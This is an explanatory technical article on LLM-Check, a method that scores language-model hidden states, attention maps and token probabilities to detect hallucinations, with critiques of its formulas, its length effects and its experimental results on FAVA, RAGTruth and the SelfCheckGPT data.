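# LLM-Check: detecting hallucinations from a language model's internal states

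## The problem LLM-Check set out to solve

LLM-Check is a set of scores for detecting hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported content, in the output of large language models. Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues describe it in *LLM-Check* (2024), a University of Maryland paper for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. To compute each score, they run a finished response through a language model once and reduce the model's internal values, or its output probabilities, to a single number. If the number passes a threshold, they count the response as hallucinated. The method doesn't need more answers from the model, a database of facts or a trained classifier. Sriramanan and colleagues claim that it detects hallucinations better than earlier methods on several datasets and runs up to 450 times faster.

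A hallucination is content in a model's response that is false, invented or unsupported by the material in the prompt. It usually looks as plausible as the correct text around it. In their conference slides, Sriramanan and colleagues show how several models answered a question about notable alumni of Monta Vista High School in Cupertino, California. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet listed people with dates and a line of biography for each, including Kamala Harris, class of 1981. The researchers marked that answer and those of GPT-4, GPT-4o and ChatGPT as hallucinations, and passed only the answer from Google's Gemini.

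Researchers define hallucination differently, which makes results from different datasets hard to compare. Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, use a broad definition: "factual errors or unverified statements given external world knowledge". Their six types are a wrong entity, a wrong relation between entities, a sentence that evidence directly contradicts, an invented thing, a subjective claim and an unverifiable claim. This definition includes the sentence "Lionel Messi is the best soccer player in the world". They found at least one hallucination in 59.8% of the ChatGPT responses they annotated. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, work with short answers and count an answer as correct when its wording overlaps enough with a reference answer. Sriramanan and colleagues object to that rule because an answer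 can include several hallucinated words without changing the overlap much.

Hallucination is still a problem in models released since 2024. In September 2026, the independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall that rewards a model for abstaining when it lacks the answer. The previous model's rate was 92%. These rates are the share of wrong guesses among the questions the model failed to answer correctly, not among all questions.

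### What happens inside a language model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama 2, the family of open models from Meta that LLM-Check mostly relies on, splits "Allosaurus" into "All", "osa" and "urus". At each position, a model outputs a next-token distribution, which assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To write a response, the model picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses two sentence openings to explain why the next-token distribution might carry information about truth. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model will probably put most of the probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", the distribution may be nearly flat, and whichever word the model picks is more likely to be wrong.

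Between the input and the output lies a stack of layers, 32 of them in the version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. At every layer the model holds a vector for each token, called the hidden state, with 4,096 numbers in this version. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, each layer adds two contributions to what the layer below passed up:

Hₗ₊₁ = Hₗ + Aₗ₊₁ + Mₗ₊₁

Hₗ is the matrix of all hidden states at layer l. M comes from a small feedforward network that processes each token separately. A comes from attention, which moves information between tokens.

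Attention uses several heads in parallel. For each token, every head computes a set of weights over that token and all earlier ones, then combines information from them in those proportions. Each token's weights are never negative and add up to one. Arranged in a square table with one row per token, the weights form the head's attention map. Every entry above the diagonal is zero because a token cannot use information from later tokens. Each diagonal entry is the weight a token gives to itself.

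A model computes all these values as it generates text, but a detector can also recover them afterwards. In teacher forcing, the detector runs the prompt and finished response through the model in a single pass, without generating new text. Because no token's values depend on later tokens, this pass yields the hidden states, attention maps and next-token distributions for every token at once. If the same model wrote the response from the same prompt, the values match those computed during generation. The procedure also works on text from other sources, so an open model can score a closed model's output.

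### How researchers grade a detector

A detector of this kind outputs a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a response counts as hallucinated. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it doesn't depend on that choice. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated response scores higher than a randomly chosen truthful one. AUROC is 50% for random guessing and 100% for perfect separation.

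A detector can have a respectable AUROC and still not be worth deploying, because most users tolerate few false alarms. TPR at 5% FPR (true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate) accounts for this by measuring the share of hallucinations a detector catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 5% of truthful responses. One of the main test sets for LLM-Check has 167 truthful and 167 hallucinated responses, so the threshold allows about eight false alarms. A detector that guesses would catch 5% of the hallucinations, also about eight.

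AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve, is easier to misread because its chance level depends on the data. Precision is the share of flagged items that are hallucinations, and recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags. At any threshold, random flagging gives a precision equal to the share of hallucinations in the data, so chance level for AUC-PR is that share, not 50%. In the dataset of Manakul and colleagues, 1,392 of 1,908 sentences contain inaccuracies, so chance level is 72.96%, and a detector with an AUC-PR of 75% is only slightly better than random flagging. When the task is to find the accurate sentences instead, chance level is 27.04%.

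### Earlier detectors and what they cost

SelfCheckGPT, the method of Manakul and colleagues, compares a response with other answers to the same prompt. Sampled answers tend to agree on facts the model learned in training, while invented details tend to vary between samples. Manakul and colleagues drew 20 extra answers for each response and tried five ways of measuring agreement. In the most accurate one, a language model judges whether each sampled answer supports a given sentence. "Yes" counts as 0 and "no" as 1, and the sentence's hallucination score is the average over the samples. This variant reached an AUC-PR of 93.42% on passages that GPT-3 had written about people with Wikipedia entries, compared with 83.21% for GPT-3's own average token probability. The method needs only text, but it requires 20 extra generations per response and then 20 comparisons per sentence, and Manakul and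 colleagues call the best variant computationally heavy.

INSIDE also looks for disagreement among sampled answers, but Chen and colleagues measure it in the hidden states. They sample ten answers and represent each by the hidden state of its last token at the middle layer. They then compute a ten-by-ten covariance matrix of these vectors, whose eigenvalues describe how far the answers spread out in different directions. The score is the average logarithm of the eigenvalues. When the answers mean much the same thing, most eigenvalues are close to zero and the score is low. A model that repeats the same mistake in every sample also gets a low score, so they clip the most extreme activations near the end of the network, hoping to make such overconfident answers less uniform.

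Sriramanan and colleagues make the same objection to consistency methods in general, that models often repeat similar errors. They add that INSIDE assesses a set of answers as a group. Its score indicates how uncertain the model is about the question but does not assess the particular response a user received.

A different approach uses labelled examples instead of sampling. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, assembled 6,084 short sentences on six topics, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba", and labelled each as true or false. They ran the sentences through a language model, recorded the hidden-layer values and trained a small neural network to predict the labels from them. To keep the network from merely learning facts about a topic, they trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending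 on the language model, compared with 50% for guessing. Once trained, a classifier like this takes very little computation to run. Most of the effort goes into labelling the examples, and a network trained on tidy one-line statements may work poorly on long, messy responses.

Mishra and colleagues' detector, FAVA, requires the most preparation. They used ChatGPT and GPT-4 to insert errors of known types into about 35,000 passages, then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to mark and correct the errors. The original FAVA also retrieves five Wikipedia documents for each response it checks. But Sriramanan and colleagues list it as working without retrieval in their comparison of methods, so their FAVA baseline may not be the full system. They test LLM-Check on two datasets from the same project, which are also called FAVA.

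LLM-Check doesn't need the extra samples that SelfCheckGPT and INSIDE do, and it has no parameters to train, unlike FAVA and the classifier of Azaria and Mitchell. It still needs a few labelled examples to set the threshold and pick the layer to read.

### The settings in which a detector may have to work

Sriramanan and colleagues classify detection problems by what the detector has available, mainly whether it has reference material, such as documents from a search, to check the response against. Systems for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supply this material because they fetch documents and place them in the prompt. A hallucination in this setting is a statement that the documents do not support. The researchers use RAGTruth for this setting, a dataset in which human annotators marked the unsupported passages in models' responses.

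Without references, the detector can rely only on what the scoring model learned in training. LLM-Check acknowledges the tacit assumption that the training data covered the topic reasonably well. It also distinguishes cases where the detector has a single response from those where it can obtain several answers to the same prompt. SelfCheckGPT and INSIDE require several answers, while LLM-Check aims to work with one, which is usually all someone has when deciding whether to trust it.

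The remaining distinction is whether the detector has access to the model that wrote the text. In the white-box setting, it can read that model's internal values. In the black-box setting, the model is closed or no longer available, so LLM-Check runs the text through an open proxy model instead. The taxonomy places this distinction under the branch with references, but it matters just as much elsewhere. For example, Mishra and colleagues collected the responses in their annotated dataset from ChatGPT and two sizes of Llama 2, so any single scoring model is a proxy for at least some of them.

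Using a proxy makes detection less accurate. Manakul and colleagues had already tried scoring GPT-3's sentences with output probabilities from the open model LLaMA-30B. The average token probability gave an AUC-PR of 75.43%, barely above chance, compared with 83.21% from GPT-3's own probabilities. Entropy, which measures how flat the whole next-token distribution is, did much better at 80.80%. Two other open models, GPT-NeoX and OPT-30B, scored near chance. Manakul and colleagues explain that models differ in how they phrase things, so a proxy may assign a low probability to an ordinary word simply because its own phrasing would be different.

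### The central assumption

The parts of LLM-Check that use hidden states or attention maps depend on the hypothesis that a model's internal values differ between truthful and hallucinated text, even when the model itself wrote the hallucination. Sriramanan and colleagues argue that when a model hallucinates, asking it the same question several times often produces some answers without the error, so the correct information must be present in the model in some form. They posit that a false statement that conflicts with this information changes the internal values in a detectable way.

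Azaria and Mitchell had made a related argument a year earlier. They reasoned that to predict text well, a model needs to represent whether the preceding sentence was true, because what follows depends on it. After "The sun orbits the Earth", the text is likely to go on to say that this is a past misconception, whereas after "The Earth orbits the sun", it is more likely to move on to the other planets.

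Azaria and Mitchell suggest several reasons why a model might write falsehoods even if it has such a representation. One is that it chooses each token before generating the rest of the sentence. Given the opening "Pluto is the smallest", GPT-4 continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false, since Pluto is among the largest. They argue that it is very hard to complete the sentence correctly after that opening. Another reason is that probability may be spread over many correct phrasings, leaving a single wrong one more likely than any of them. Random sampling also sometimes picks an unlikely word.

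These explanations fit cases where the model has the right information but fails to use it. Another of Azaria and Mitchell's examples is harder for the hypothesis to explain. After writing "Tiztoutine has a population of", about a small town in Morocco, a model must supply a number. If its training data never contained one, nothing stored in the model contradicts its guess. A detector might still pick up uncertainty, but that is a different signal from conflict with a known fact. If the model learned a falsehood from its training data, there may be neither conflict nor uncertainty to detect.

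The classifier results are evidence that hidden states carry some information about truth, at least for short, simple sentences. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) disputes even this, arguing that internal states mainly reflect the recall of knowledge, not truthfulness. LLM-Check also relies on a stronger claim than Azaria and Mitchell demonstrated. Their network learned from thousands of labelled examples which combination of 4,096 values to use. LLM-Check instead uses a formula fixed in advance, so the trace of a hallucination has to be large enough, and consistent enough in direction, to show up in a single score computed without training.

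## How the scores are computed

LLM-Check computes five scores from the same input. The detector joins the prompt and the finished response into one sequence of m tokens, with markers that separate the user's text from the answer. It runs this sequence through the model by teacher forcing. One score uses the hidden states, one uses the attention maps and three use the next-token probabilities. Sriramanan and colleagues leave out the feedforward networks, which don't capture interactions between tokens. All logarithms are natural.

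### The Hidden Score

The Hidden Score measures how widely a text's hidden states spread out. At one layer, the hidden states form a matrix H with d rows, one for each number in a hidden state, and m columns, one for each token. Multiplying the transpose of H by H gives HᵀH, an m-by-m table of dot products between every pair of hidden states. The score is the logarithm of this table's determinant, divided by m:

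Hidden Score = (1/m) log det(HᵀH) = (2/m) Σ log σᵢ

The numbers σ₁ to σₘ are the singular values of H, which describe how far its columns stretch along m perpendicular directions. INSIDE computes a similar log-determinant across several answers instead of across the tokens of one text. It also subtracts the mean first, which made no noticeable difference when Sriramanan and colleagues tried it.

The determinant is the squared volume of the shape that the hidden states span, which is a parallelogram for two states, a slanted box for three, and a higher-dimensional equivalent for more. Two hidden states of length 1 at an angle of 90 degrees span a square of area 1, so the determinant is 1 and the score is 0. At 30 degrees, the area is 0.5 and the determinant is 0.25, so the score is ½ log 0.25, or about −0.69. If both point in the same direction, the area is zero and the score falls to minus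 infinity.

For a longer text, one can build up the volume token by token, multiplying it each time by the new hidden state's distance from the space spanned by the earlier ones. The Hidden Score is therefore the average, over all tokens, of the logarithm of that squared distance. A token contributes a lot if its hidden state is long and points in a new direction, and little if its hidden state is nearly a combination of earlier ones.

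Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, describe a large volume as a sign of a more diffuse representation and associate it with hallucination. But the link reversed in one of their tests, where they made responses incoherent by repeating the same sentence with a different numerical answer each time. The Hidden Score's AUROC on these responses was 3% across three subjects, meaning that an incoherent response almost always scored lower than a correct one. The low scores fit the geometry, since near-copies of a sentence add few new directions.

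The score also depends on the scale of the hidden states. Doubling every hidden state leaves the angles unchanged but adds 2 log 2, or about 1.39, to the score. That is twice the size of the change from narrowing the angle from 90 to 30 degrees in the example above. A threshold chosen for one layer or model may therefore be wrong for another whose hidden states have larger norms. *D-Score* (2026) describes a detector that avoids this problem by using only ratios between singular values.

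The formula fails when tokens outnumber dimensions. Each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so at most 4,096 hidden states can point in independent directions. Any further token makes the determinant zero and its logarithm minus infinity. The usual remedy is regularization, which adds a small constant to the diagonal of the table. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, adds 0.001 in its version of INSIDE's score and also sets a minimum for the singular values. If the Hidden Score used the same constant, each zero eigenvalue of the table would contribute log 0.001, or about −6.9, to the sum. The score of a very long text would then depend partly on the choice of constant.

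### The Attention Score

The Attention Score measures how much weight tokens give to themselves. It is also an average log-determinant, this time of the attention maps. Consider one head's map for a text of three tokens:

| | Weight on token 1 | Weight on token 2 | Weight on token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

A determinant is the product of a matrix's eigenvalues, and finding eigenvalues usually takes some work. Here it takes none. The eigenvalues of a map K are the values of λ that make det(K − λI) zero. Because every entry above the diagonal is zero, this determinant is simply the product of the diagonal entries, (1 − λ)(0.5 − λ)(0.1 − λ). It is zero when λ is 1, 0.5 or 0.1, so the eigenvalues are the diagonal entries themselves. The same argument works for a map of any size, and the score for a layer with a heads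 needs only the diagonals:

Attention Score = (1/(a·m)) Σ over heads Σ over tokens log Kⱼⱼ

For the map above, the logarithms are 0, −0.69 and −2.30, and their mean is about −1.00. If the third token's weight on itself were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the mean would rise to about −0.46. The first token always contributes zero because it can attend only to itself.

The score ignores how a token divides the attention weight it doesn't put on itself. If the third token put 0.3 on the first token and 0.6 on the second, the result would still be −1.00. Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026) make this point in *Self-Attention as Transport*, writing that the score discards off-diagonal structure. A response can therefore get the same score whether it draws on the right or wrong part of a document.

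One reason Sriramanan and colleagues give for looking only at eigenvalues is that eigenvectors with distinct eigenvalues are orthogonal. That holds for symmetric matrices, but as Dahlem and colleagues show, a causal attention map is symmetric only if every token attends only to itself. For example, the two-token map with rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) has eigenvalues 1 and 0.5, but its eigenvectors, (1, 1) and (0, 1), meet at 45 degrees, not 90. The mistake doesn't affect the formula, which doesn't use the eigenvectors, but it invalidates one of the reasons for ignoring them.

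Later papers describe the score in slightly different ways. Yeats and colleagues average over heads and tokens at one layer, as in the formula above. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) describes a sum over heads, which changes the scale but not the ranking of responses. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version that also combines layers, which can change the ranking. Results for "AttentionScore" in different papers may therefore be for different quantities.

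### The "Big Al" example

Sriramanan and colleagues illustrate the Attention Score with a truthful and a hallucinated version of a passage about a television program on dinosaurs. The prompt supplies several reference texts and asks for a blog article based only on them. The hallucinated version changes "The Ballad of Big Al" to "The Song of Big Al", an Allosaurus specimen to a Tyrannosaurus specimen, and the Discovery Channel to the National Geographic Channel. Both versions have the same number of tokens, so length can't explain a difference in score.

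The researchers ran both versions through Llama 2 and recorded the logarithm of each token's weight on itself at an intermediate layer, averaged over heads. They report these means for the phrases that differ:

| Phrase | Hallucinated version | Truthful version |
|---|---|---|
| Title | −5.42 | −5.85 |
| Television channel | −5.83 | −6.60 |
| Dinosaur and the words after it | −5.62 | −5.91 |

The hallucinated phrases score higher in all three cases. For the title, the means correspond to typical self-weights of about 0.44% in the hallucinated version and 0.29% in the truthful one. The opening "The" scores −4.99 in both titles because the text up to that point is identical. Tokens after the changed words also score higher in the hallucinated versions. The "of" in "The Song of Big Al" scores −5.56, compared with −6.72 in the truthful title, and the two tokens of "specimen" score higher after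 "Tyrannosaurus" than after "Allosaurus".

When Sriramanan and colleagues add up the differences from the first token onward, the running total doesn't rise steadily, but the hallucinated version's cumulative score stays higher throughout. They report the same pattern more generally, including in responses of different lengths, although later studies disagree about the direction. They don't explain why a false statement should make tokens attend more to themselves. One possibility is that the earlier text contains less that is relevant to such tokens, but the example can't test this. It is also a single pair with deliberately inserted errors, so the higher scores might reflect awkward edits as well as falsehood.

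### Why averaging does not remove the effect of length

Sriramanan and colleagues divide both scores by m so that a score doesn't grow just because a longer text has more terms to add up. But the terms themselves also change along the text. A token near the end has more earlier tokens to attend to, so it usually gives less weight to itself.

A simple calculation, which does not come from the LLM-Check paper, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens. Token i then gives itself a weight of 1/i, and the Attention Score is

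−(log 1 + log 2 + … + log m)/m = −log(m!)/m

This is about −3.64 for 100 tokens and −5.00 for 400, regardless of whether the text is true. The 1.36 difference is about three times the gap between the two Big Al titles. Real heads don't attend evenly, so the actual effect may be smaller or larger. Dahlem and colleagues also take 1/i as the expected self-weight and warn that the Attention Score depends on length.

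If higher scores indicate hallucination, this effect makes long responses look more truthful. That would make the Attention Score less accurate on HaluEval, a common benchmark where Dahlem and colleagues found that hallucinated responses tend to be longer (the correlation between length and hallucination is 0.70). It would make the score more accurate on MedHallu, a medical benchmark where they found that hallucinated responses tend to be slightly shorter (a correlation of −0.21).

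The prompt also affects the score, because m covers both the prompt and the response. Suppose a 100-token response follows a 900-token prompt, and each response token scores 0.43 higher when the response is hallucinated. The average over the whole sequence then rises by only 0.043. Two responses to the same prompt remain comparable because they share the prompt's contribution. Across different prompts, variation in that contribution could easily hide such a small difference. Averaging over only the response tokens would avoid this dilution.

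The Hidden Score is also related to length. As a text grows, its earlier hidden states span a larger space, which leaves fewer new directions for the next one. Dahlem and colleagues identify another length effect, on the order of log(m − 1), in the version of the score that subtracts the mean. In practice the relationship seems modest. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of hallucination detectors on short question answering, reports correlations between this score and response length of −0.19 for a Llama 3.1 model and 0.31 for a Mistral model.

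### The output-probability scores

The other three scores use next-token probabilities and cover only the response. If the prompt has n tokens, the response runs from token n+1 to token m and contains m − n tokens. The formulas printed in the LLM-Check paper start one token too early, at the end of the prompt, and divide by m − n + 1. With the indices corrected, perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/(m − n)) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)), summing over i = n+1, …, m

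Here p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gives to the token that appears at position i. If a response has three tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. If one of the three has a probability of 0.01 instead, the perplexity rises to about 7.4. Sriramanan and colleagues expect factual sentences on topics from the training data to have high probabilities, and therefore low perplexity.

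Logit entropy measures how uncertain the model was at each position, whichever token the response contains:

LogitEnt = −(1/(m − n)) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ, summing over i = n+1, …, m and j = 1, …, 50

The number pᵢⱼ is the probability of the j-th most likely token at position i. Perplexity and entropy don't always rise together. If a response continues "Lionel Messi is a" with "violinist", perplexity goes up because the word is improbable, but entropy at that position stays low because the model gave "footballer" a high probability.

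Sriramanan and colleagues keep only the 50 most likely tokens because they consider the contribution of very unlikely ones mostly noise. Since the formula doesn't rescale the 50 probabilities to add up to one, an extremely uncertain distribution can get a low entropy score, as a confident one would. A distribution spread evenly over 50 tokens scores 3.91, while one spread evenly over 1,000 tokens scores only 0.35, even though it is more uncertain.

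Windowed logit entropy is meant to detect short errors in long responses. It averages the entropy within overlapping windows of tokens and keeps the highest average. For example, a 200-token response might have an entropy of 3 in an invented 10-token passage and 0.5 everywhere else. The average over the whole response is 0.625, close to the 0.5 of a response without the error, but a 10-token window that covers the passage gives 3. However, a longer response has more windows, so it is more likely to contain a high one by chance. Dahlem and colleagues note that the maximum entropy tends to grow with length for this reason.

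They consider averages such as perplexity to be less affected by response length. But in *The Illusion of Progress*, the correlation between perplexity and response length is 0.84 for the Llama model and −0.42 for the Mistral model. The formula doesn't require such a relationship, so it probably reflects the kinds of answers each model writes. A detector's scores can therefore correlate with length even if its formula corrects for it.

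### Scoring with a proxy model

When the model that wrote the response is closed, the detector applies the same formulas to a proxy model's values. The score then reflects how the proxy processes the text and contains no direct information about the original model's internal values. If a GPT-4 response includes an obscure but true fact that Llama 2 never learned, Llama 2 may process it much as it would an invented one. If both models learned the same falsehood, the proxy's values may show no sign of the error. The original hypothesis was that a model's internal values change when it contradicts its own knowledge. Using a proxy requires the different assumption that the proxy's values change when the text contradicts the proxy's knowledge.

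Even in the white-box setting, the tokens alone don't indicate whether the model generated them. Yeats and colleagues rely on this when they feed a model templated answers and treat the resulting hidden states as a reasonable substitute for those of natural hallucinations. This substitute is less reliable when the phrasing differs from the model's own, a problem Manakul and colleagues also had with proxy models.

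Other researchers have also used proxy models. *Sample Transform Cost-Based Training-Free Hallucination Detector for Large Language Models* (2026) follows LLM-Check in using an accessible model to process a closed model's output, but compares several sampled answers. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) uses a proxy's token probabilities to check the actions of AI agents. Its proxies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters had AUROC values within 1.5 percentage points of each other, though the larger model did better when asked for an explicit verdict instead. A bigger proxy may therefore do little to improve scores based on token probabilities, although the AUROC values were modest for both sizes, at roughly 60% to 70%.

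### From score to verdict

The last step is to compare the score with a threshold, which has to suit the texts being checked. Yeats and colleagues tested wrong numerical answers in mathematics, history and counting. For the largest errors, the Attention Score's AUROC was 86% in mathematics, 75% in history and 65% in counting, but 60% when they mixed all three. Typical scores differed so much between subjects that a correct answer in one could score higher than a wrong answer in another.

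Sriramanan and colleagues consider the Attention Score consistent across domains because its mean was similar in three parts of their main test set (−4.97, −4.94 and −5.12). These means alone aren't enough to show this, because the largest difference between them, 0.18, is harmless only if the scores of truthful and hallucinated responses differ by much more.

Whether a high or a low score indicates a hallucination can also depend on the kind of error. Sriramanan and colleagues found that high perplexity helped to detect wrong relations between entities, while low perplexity helped to detect wrong entities. They suggest flagging scores that fall within certain intervals instead of using a single cutoff. That would require more labelled data to find the intervals for each kind of error.

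The five scores measure different things, and Sriramanan and colleagues tried combining them in preliminary experiments. They used logistic regression, a simple classifier that learns a weight for each score from labelled examples. On their main test set, the combination did not perform appreciably better than the Attention Score alone. They suggest that a combination that works across many kinds of hallucination is hard to learn, and they kept the scores separate.

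## What the paper's experiments show about accuracy and speed

Sriramanan and colleagues tested the scores on four datasets, and no single score was best on all of them. The table shows AUROC on three of the datasets, with the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 as the scoring model. On the fourth, a set of sentences about people, they reported AUC-PR instead.

| Dataset | Attention Score | Hidden Score | Perplexity | Windowed entropy |
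|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot responses (FAVA-Annotation) | 72.34% | 58.44% | 53.22% | 56.90% |
| News summaries by the scoring model itself (RAGTruth) | 54.19% | 54.11% | 53.73% | 52.08% |
| News summaries by four other models (RAGTruth) | 58.30% | 57.24% | 53.27% | 54.58% |
| Inserted errors (FAVA training data) | 69.57% | 51.44% | 74.20% | 77.00% |

The Attention Score leads by a large margin only on the chatbot responses. For the Hidden and Attention Scores, the researchers computed results at every layer and reported the best one.

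### Factual errors in chatbot responses

FAVA-Annotation is the main test of detection without reference documents. Mishra and colleagues gave 200 questions and instructions to ChatGPT and two sizes of Llama 2, and two trained students annotated each response. The annotators agreed on whether a sentence contained an error for 75.1% of sentences, so some labels are debatable. Sriramanan and colleagues counted a response as hallucinated if any error was marked in it, and used 167 hallucinated and 167 truthful responses.

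The Attention Score's AUROC of 72.34% was well above those of INSIDE (59.03%) and the Hidden Score (58.44%). It was also the best of the five scores with two other scoring models, at 71.69% with Vicuna-7B and 68.19% with Llama 3 8B. But when the threshold allowed only 5% false alarms, the Attention Score detected 14.97% of the hallucinations (25 responses), only slightly more than INSIDE's 13.17% (22 responses). With Vicuna as the scoring model, the Attention Score detected 41.

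The comparison also put the sampling methods at a disadvantage. SelfCheckGPT and INSIDE need answers from the model being tested, but Sriramanan and colleagues took the 20 extra answers from GPT-3, which wrote none of the responses in this dataset. Because INSIDE scores only the extra answers, a correct ChatGPT response and a wrong Llama 2 response to the same question would get the same score.

Some of the published numbers are probably wrong. For perplexity, logit entropy and windowed entropy, the AUROC, accuracy and TPR at 5% FPR are identical for Llama 2 and Llama 3 to two decimal places. Nine exact matches are very unlikely because the two models have different vocabularies and training data. Someone probably copied the values from one part of the table to the other, although the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, differ. The mistake doesn't affect the Attention Score, but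 it makes the output-probability results on this dataset unreliable for Llama 3, or possibly for Llama 2.

Sriramanan and colleagues also tested five types of hallucination separately:

| Type | Responses | Hidden Score | Attention Score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entity | 374 | 67.93% | 64.64% | 60.14% |
| Wrong relation | 50 | 58.72% | 64.32% | 58.08% |
| Invented thing | 120 | 80.53% | 75.22% | 69.03% |
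| Subjective claim | 182 | 56.32% | 67.14% | 48.36% |
| Unverifiable claim | 174 | 63.32% | 67.83% | 49.25% |

All three scores were most accurate on invented things, such as a book that doesn't exist. The Hidden Score reached 80.53% on these, its best result in the paper. The Attention Score caught more of them at a 5% false alarm rate, however (31.67% against 16.67%). Subjective claims were harder for the Hidden Score and perplexity, which is unsurprising because an opinion conflicts with no fact and may be a common thing to write. The test for wrong entities has more responses than the main test, so the five tests are not just subsets of the main test, and their results need not average to the overall figures.

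### Sentences about people

The SelfCheckGPT dataset consists of 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, with a label for each of their 1,908 sentences. To score a sentence, Sriramanan and colleagues used an input with a line naming the subject, followed by the passage up to and including that sentence. The Attention Score reached an AUC-PR of 80.04% with Llama 2 and 79.96% with Llama 3. SelfCheckGPT's prompt variant, with Llama 2 as the judge, reached 72.84%, which is no better than the 72.96% expected from random flagging.

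Manakul and colleagues originally reported 93.42% for the same method on the same data, with ChatGPT as the judge. Sriramanan and colleagues suspect that this figure was biased because GPT-3 wrote the passages and the extra answers, and similar models judged them. But in the original results, a variant of SelfCheckGPT that checks for contradictions with DeBERTa, a much smaller model of a different kind, reached 92.50%, which doesn't fit this explanation well. A simpler explanation is that Llama 2 7B is a poor judge. Manakul and colleagues had already warned that weaker models, including the original LLaMA, failed to assess consistency when prompted this way.

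Their results also include an AUC-PR of 79.65% for the highest token entropy in each sentence, with the original LLaMA 7B as a proxy. The Attention Score is only 0.39 points better than this simple measure, although it uses a newer model and the best of its layers.

Sriramanan and colleagues tried adding the extra answers to the prompt and averaging the resulting Attention Scores. This took longer and gave a slightly lower AUC-PR of 79.46% with Llama 2. The extra answers therefore did not improve the method's accuracy on this dataset, though they help SelfCheckGPT a great deal when it uses a good judge.

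### News summaries with the source article

LLM-Check tests the setting with reference material on *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of nearly 18,000 responses from six models. The tests use its summaries of 943 news articles. Llama 2 7B, the scoring model, wrote some of these summaries, and GPT-4, Mistral 7B and larger versions of Llama 2 wrote the rest.

All the scores did poorly. The Attention Score's AUROC was 54.19% on the scoring model's own summaries, 55.37% on Mistral's, about 60% on those of the two larger Llama models and 63.51% on GPT-4's. Sriramanan and colleagues conclude that LLM-Check performs better on larger models. The GPT-4 result is weak support for this because it appears to depend on only 54 summaries, 27 of them hallucinated. The TPR values for GPT-4 are all 0%, 3.70% or 7.41%, which correspond to 0, 1 and 2 out of 27. The same reasoning gives 145,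 101 and 193 hallucinated summaries for the other models, and weighting by these group sizes reproduces the published overall average of 58.30% exactly. GPT-4 hallucinated in only 74 of its 943 summaries, so there were few to choose from.

The 54.19% is the more troubling result. If a model's internal values change when it contradicts what it learned in training, the change should be easiest to find in the model's own text. The figure may be low partly because of how hallucination is defined. Niu and colleagues also label true statements as hallucinations if the article doesn't support them, such as the correct name of a local officer whom the article never names. If the model learned that name in training, writing it creates no contradiction for the internal values to reflect.

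The long prompts probably also diluted the Attention Score, since the summary is about a sixth of the combined text in the larger group of articles. Niu and colleagues found more hallucinated passages in summaries of longer articles, with 0.44 per summary for the longest third of articles and 0.29 for the shortest third. Longer texts tend to get lower Attention Scores, so this pattern makes hallucinations harder to detect with the score.

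### Errors inserted into correct text

The last test uses 250 pairs of correct and altered passages from FAVA's training data, with reference texts in the prompt. The "Big Al" passages are one of these pairs.

Here the output-probability scores were the most accurate. With Llama 2, windowed entropy reached an AUROC of 77.00% and caught 34% of the hallucinations at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 69.57% and 11.6% for the Attention Score. With Llama 3, logit entropy had the highest AUROC, 79.24%. The Hidden Score was almost at chance.

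Sriramanan and colleagues suggest that inserting errors changes the probabilities of the whole sequence. A model that hallucinates writes words it considers likely, but an editor who swaps in a false name may make the text less predictable to the model, which changes the next-token probabilities. If so, the 77% partly measures how well the score detects editing, and it would be lower for natural hallucinations. The same two entropy scores reached at most 57% on FAVA-Annotation, which fits this interpretation.

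### How much depends on the choice of layer

Picking the best of 32 layers on the test data makes a score look better than it is. If none of the layers carried any information and their results varied independently, the best layer would still reach an AUROC of about 56.5% on average across 334 responses by chance. The layers' results are actually correlated, so the effect is smaller. The Attention Score's 72.34% is far above 56.5%, but the Hidden Score's 58.44% is only about two points above it. On RAGTruth, the equivalent level for the scoring model's own summaries is about 55.7%, which is higher than either score achieved.

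Sriramanan and colleagues tested whether a small sample could identify a good layer by repeating the layer comparison with 5, 20 and 50 pairs from FAVA-Annotation. They saw broadly the same pattern as in the full dataset, with layers 19 to 23 close to the best for the Attention Score. The best layers for the three scoring models are also in this range, at 21 for Llama 2, 19 for Vicuna and 23 for Llama 3, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to noise alone. The choice of layer still matters within this range. Moving from layer 21 to layer 19 in Llama 2 slightly lowers AUROC but raises the share of hallucinations caught at a 5% false alarm rate from 14.97% to 23.35%.

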